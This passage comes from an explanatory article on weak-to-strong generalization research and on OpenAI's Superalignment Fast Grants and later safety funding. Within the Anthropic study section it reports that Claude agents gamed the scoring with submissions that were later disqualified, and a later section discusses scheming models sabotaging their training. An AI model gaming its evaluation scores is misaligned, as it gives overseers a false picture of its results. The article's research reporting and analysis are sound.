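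The proof requires that the main direction in the data is detectable and roughly matches the task, that the supervisor's bias is limited, and that training takes small steps. In three worked examples, the guarantee covers only starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

Yao and colleagues then tested the idea on real models, using 154 snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, with supervisors of about a billion parameters. The models judged which answers were more helpful or harmless. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did better, until the improvement leveled off. A linear probe's accuracy on a snapshot predicted the student's success better than the snapshot's pretraining loss did.

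In Yao and colleagues' model, the student without pretraining fails even when the labels are correct, so that half of their theory is about learning hard tasks in general rather than weak supervision. They also cite theoretical papers in which a student with no pretraining beats its teacher, for example because early stopping keeps a larger network from fitting the teacher's errors. They limit their claim to language models, where the snapshots support it well. This makes pretraining leakage a more serious worry, since weak labels seem to work only when pretraining has already made the right answer easy to extract.

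A very large gap between the models could also be a problem. A LessWrong post titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that a strong enough student with a weak enough teacher will eventually learn the teacher's errors. In the geometric picture, the student's region grows until it includes the weak labels. The 2023 chess results, where PGR fell as the student grew, are consistent with this argument.

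### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the experiments so far, the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had learned from, but people overseeing a superhuman model would often have to judge things unlike anything they had seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor.

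They found much the same with more natural changes, using wildlife photos from new camera locations, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods. The models were AlexNet and a DINO student, as in 2023. Ordinary training recovered about 61% of the gap on familiar photographs, but an average of only 1.8% on these three datasets. The confidence loss raised this average to 2.8%, and bootstrapping, which trains through models of intermediate size, raised it to 6.7%. Ordinary training did better on text, recovering between 11% and 50% of the gap on product reviews by new reviewers, depending on the models.

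Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gives the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one that is. With three supervisors, average PGR on the image datasets rose to 16%. Averaging the three supervisors' labels gave 10%, so much of the improvement comes from having more than one supervisor. Jeon and colleagues describe the step from 10% to 16% as a 55% improvement, but average accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 51.5%, with the ceiling at 81.2%.

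Jeon and colleagues also trained models to write answers, which the 2023 experiments had not done. A small Qwen model that had learned to judge helpfulness supplied the preferences for training a larger one to be harmless. With GPT-4o as the judge, the larger model's answers won 61.4% of comparisons after ordinary training and 64.0% with RAVEN, against a ceiling of 67.0%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't answer Leike's question about how robust reward models are, because the experiment trained the larger model directly on the preferences and had no separate reward model to exploit.

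### Nine Claude agents take up the problem

The 2023 methods did worst on reward modeling. Wen and colleagues, including former Superalignment team members Leike and Kirchner, returned to the problem at Anthropic in April 2026. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one in choosing the better of two chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

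The agents' methods rely heavily on the student's own judgment of the answers, which the confidence loss and the selective method also use. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal state, without using correct labels, for a signal of which answer is better, and trains mostly on examples where this signal agrees with the supervisor. It then adjusts the student to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines the label with the student's judgment, and retrains the student on the result.

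The student doesn't always have enough existing ability to draw on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about double the human-tuned methods. A second method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding, where its unaided answers were much weaker.

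The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's preferences between answers, which were too weak to correct the labels. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78, so the highest-scoring method may still be untested in production. The Decoder claimed in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results had "vanished in production", but one trial of one method is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

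The agents also gamed the scoring in ways no researcher had predicted. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could still learn from the scores of their unlimited submissions. The 0.97 figure therefore overstates their success, and the results on math and coding are better evidence. The comparison with people also favored the agents, which had 800 working hours between them and could invent new methods.

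In August, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader job. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, out of small open models. For all ten, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

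Each method had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check was too coarse to catch a moderate loss. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain drops in all ten.

The experiment closest to the Superalignment team's plan had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. This suggests that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, though these two were close in ability and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the audit score, and no equivalent score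 exists for problems that people don't yet know how to measure.

### The dispute over the analogy

In the Alignment Forum thread on Burns and colleagues' 2023 paper, a commenter raised an early objection about what the paper was supposed to model. The commenter said that a student model copying its teacher's preferences could be good, since people want an AI to adopt their preferences rather than replace them with some "correct" set. The paper's view of copying as a problem makes sense if people know what outcome they want but can't tell which action leads to it. But in that case, the commenter argued, people's ratings of actions would be close to random, so they should stop collecting them. They could instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks they understand, and then tell it what they want.

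Burns and colleagues had acknowledged that their setup differs from the real problem but maintained that it captures some of the key difficulties. Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests a better answer, that people would be supervising models only somewhat more capable than themselves. As rough guesses, he put the target at models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, and superintelligence at more than ten billion times. For models near the human-level end of the target range, human ratings would be flawed but far from random.

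The commenter's alternative also requires generalization, because a model that follows instructions on tasks people can check must keep following them on tasks people can't. The commenter openly assumes that it would. Generalizing this way may well be easier than learning from bad ratings, but it is another version of the same problem. *Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique*, a later forum post, suggests treating the weak-to-strong setup as a model of that problem that researchers can use to test any oversight method.

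In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and three co-authors had already argued in December 2023 that researchers should stop treating the two approaches as separate. Both try to make up for a weak supervisor, they wrote, so researchers should combine them and test each against the other. For example, a rater could read the model's critiques before choosing between two answers, and a reward model could then learn from those choices with a confidence loss. Wen and colleagues later made one such comparison. One of their four hand-tuned methods trained the student to write critiques for its supervisor, and none of the four scored above 0.23 on chat answers.

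A commenter on the post by Radhakrishnan and his co-authors raised the harder problem of a model that deliberately undermines its training. The commenter expected some forms of scalable oversight to survive a test in which a hostile team prepares the model to sabotage the method, but thought it impossible for weak-to-strong training to survive one. Radhakrishnan and his co-authors wrote that such a test is probably too harsh, because the hostile team could tamper with the model's internals in ways that a real scheming model probably couldn't. Even so, they didn't see how to become confident that weak-to-strong training would work on a scheming model. The experiments in this section don't address this doubt, since none of them used a student that was trying to deceive its supervisor.

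Leike was more hopeful in January 2026, before either Anthropic study came out. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that simple fixes had made recent models much better behaved and that an automated alignment researcher was in sight. But he called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear way to score an answer, but he said it hadn't made much progress.

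Alignment research is itself a hard, fuzzy task, which looks like a serious obstacle to automating it. Leike answered that researchers have made parts of it measurable, including weak-to-strong training through PGR, and that people can read and check the work of a human-level researcher. Within months, the April study supported his first point. But PGR is measurable only because the experimenters already have the correct labels.

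For the remaining judgment calls, Leike proposed having models try many ideas and replicate the interesting results many times. A reader replied that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, so agreement between them would prove little. The Anthropic studies give this worry some support. Without different starting directions, the April agents quickly settled on a few similar approaches, and in August 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. These approaches may have been good, but nine copies of a model probably check each other's work much less independently than nine people would.

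## The $10 million Fast Grants program

The Superalignment team also tried to get people outside OpenAI to work on its problem. On 14 December 2023, the day the weak-to-strong paper came out, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

OpenAI first planned to spend some of the money on prizes. In a talk five days earlier, Burns promised $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved that money into the grants. A prize only rewards work that someone has already found a way to fund, so grants suited a program meant to attract newcomers better. The drawback was that OpenAI had to judge proposals instead of finished research.

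### What OpenAI offered and asked for

OpenAI's announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the compute money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Students who needed more compute could apply for an ordinary grant.

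OpenAI took applications until 18 February 2024 and promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline. Applicants should have heard back by mid-March, about three months after the launch and two months before the team closed. OpenAI advised them to keep the application short and to be concrete about their background, their plan and why the work mattered for alignment.

Applicants did not need any experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was looking for people who wanted to try it for the first time. Burns also appealed to newcomers in his talk. He argued that academics could contribute right away because weak-to-strong experiments need little compute and resemble ordinary machine learning research more than any other alignment work does.

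The announcement listed three main research directions, which were weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight, and interpretability. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI hoped it might lead to an AI lie detector. OpenAI also invited work on other topics, including honesty, tests of dangerous or unwanted behavior, robustness to inputs designed to make a model fail, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

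The three main directions were also the team's own research directions. This made it easier for its researchers to judge proposals and advise grantees, but an applicant who thought the team's whole approach was mistaken would have had to apply under "many other research directions".

OpenAI required grantees only to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end of the grant. It also planned to invite them to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and to hold office hours.

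### Schmidt's share and the size of the program

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much of the $10 million came from Schmidt. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes his share only as "a portion". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI lists first among the program's contributors, thanked Schmidt for the support in For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants* but gave no amount.

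The most specific claim comes from a comment on a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, while OpenAI publicized and ran the program. The commenter gave no source, but OpenAI's accounts are consistent with the claim. OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported $5,023,159 in contributions in its 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, up from $1,611 the year before. A $5 million gift from Schmidt would explain the increase, so half is a reasonable guess, but the total does not identify the donor, and a gift from someone else might also explain it.

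Ten million dollars was a lot for the field at the time. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The US National Science Foundation had planned $10 million a year for AI safety in 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of the total coming from Open Philanthropy. The smallest ordinary Fast Grant was $100,000, four times the median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individuals.

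The $10 million was a small sum for OpenAI, which had raised over $11 billion according to the overview. The overview also puts the full cost of an OpenAI employee at roughly $600,000 a year. The $10 million would pay for about 17 employees for a year at that rate, or for 66 student fellowships. Students have less experience and much less access to frontier models, but the comparison shows why a company short of alignment researchers might want to fund them.

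The forum's reaction was friendly but brief. Another commenter on Yadav's post encouraged effective altruist organizations and independent researchers to apply, mainly because the movement would need money from outside its usual donors as it grew.

### Where the money went

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of recipients. The best substitute is the OpenAI nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which lists 14 payments to 13 American institutions for a "Superalignment Research Grant", totaling $4,927,000.

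| Recipient | Amount paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
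| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

These payments almost certainly came from the program, although the name "Fast Grants" does not appear in the return. The label and the year match the program, and all 14 amounts fall within the advertised range. A single payment may cover several projects at one university, so the table does not show the size of individual grants.

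The top five universities received about two thirds of this money. The program was keen to fund newcomers to alignment, and these could include professors at universities such as Berkeley or Princeton. OpenAI's return lists institutions, not researchers, so it doesn't show how many grantees were new to the field.

The payments account for about half of the $10 million. On the same return, the nonprofit reported no grants to individuals and no sizable grants to foreign organizations, so the return must omit the student fellowships and any awards to independent researchers or universities abroad. OpenAI could have paid for those through its for-profit company or in a different year, so the rest of the money did not necessarily go unspent.

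The return also gives no payment dates within 2024, so it is hard to tell what happened to the program after the team closed in May. The money clearly reached many of the universities, but some or all of it may have arrived before then. It is less clear what happened to the Slack workspace and the office hours. OpenAI's list of contributors to the program includes Sutskever, Leike and William Saunders, who had all left by the middle of May. OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowship after its first year if it went well, but there is no public sign that the fellowship continued.

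### Tracing the results

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, so acknowledgments can connect the grants to published work. For example, in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which came out in July 2024, one author acknowledges support from "an OpenAI Superalignment grant" and from Stanford Data Science.

The grant probably made little difference to whether this paper appeared. The paper has many authors, whose other funders include Open Philanthropy, Google, the National Science Foundation and a Canadian research institute, and it came out only about four months after OpenAI was due to answer applicants. Its subject, technical problems in AI governance, was not one of the program's named directions. The grant most likely supported the recipient's research in general, which happened to include this paper.

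EleutherAI's grant is closer to the program's purpose. In the year it received the $250,000, the group repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on open models and found no method that reliably beat ordinary training. The grant probably paid for this work, since the topic and timing fit, but the tax return does not describe the project. If the grant did pay for it, OpenAI got a useful and fairly discouraging check on its own result.

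Even a complete list of acknowledgments would show only that funded researchers published something, not whether they would have done the same work with other money, which is quite possible for established labs at rich universities. The program's effect would be easier to see in people who moved into alignment because of it. Measuring that would require comparing the grantees' later careers with those of applicants OpenAI narrowly turned down, and only OpenAI knows who they were.

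### OpenAI's later funding of outside research

OpenAI has continued to pay for safety research elsewhere. Its nonprofit's tax return for 2024 also includes $333,333 for the Center for AI Safety and $1 million for an "AI Safety Fund". The second payment probably went to the fund of that name at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. That fund mostly pays for tests of what AI systems can do. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from over 100 proposals, including one at Morgan State University that compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

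In February 2026, OpenAI made a larger contribution, giving £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the Alignment Project, a program led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This was about a fifth of the project's £27 million. Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, had backed the project since it began in July 2025. OpenAI also announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026.

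UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the Alignment Project chose its grantees slowly and in stages. More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team ability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, or about one application in thirteen. UK AISI gives the 2025 grant range as £50,000 to £1 million, and the project can also provide cloud computing.

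The process took about seven months from launch to the announcement of the winners, more than twice as long as OpenAI had allowed for the Fast Grants. A fast decision matters to a student deciding what to work on next year, but the slower process gave applicants expert help with their proposals and left the choice to an organization that does not sell AI models. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen and would only let the program support more of the teams that had passed review, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

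The funded projects also cover more fields than the Fast Grants' main directions. Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember about its users and what it should forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

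A third project is close to the Superalignment team's own work. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The team's prover-verifier games had a similar aim but needed an answer key. One of LawZero's goals is to judge how reliable information from the web is, and there is often no answer key for that.
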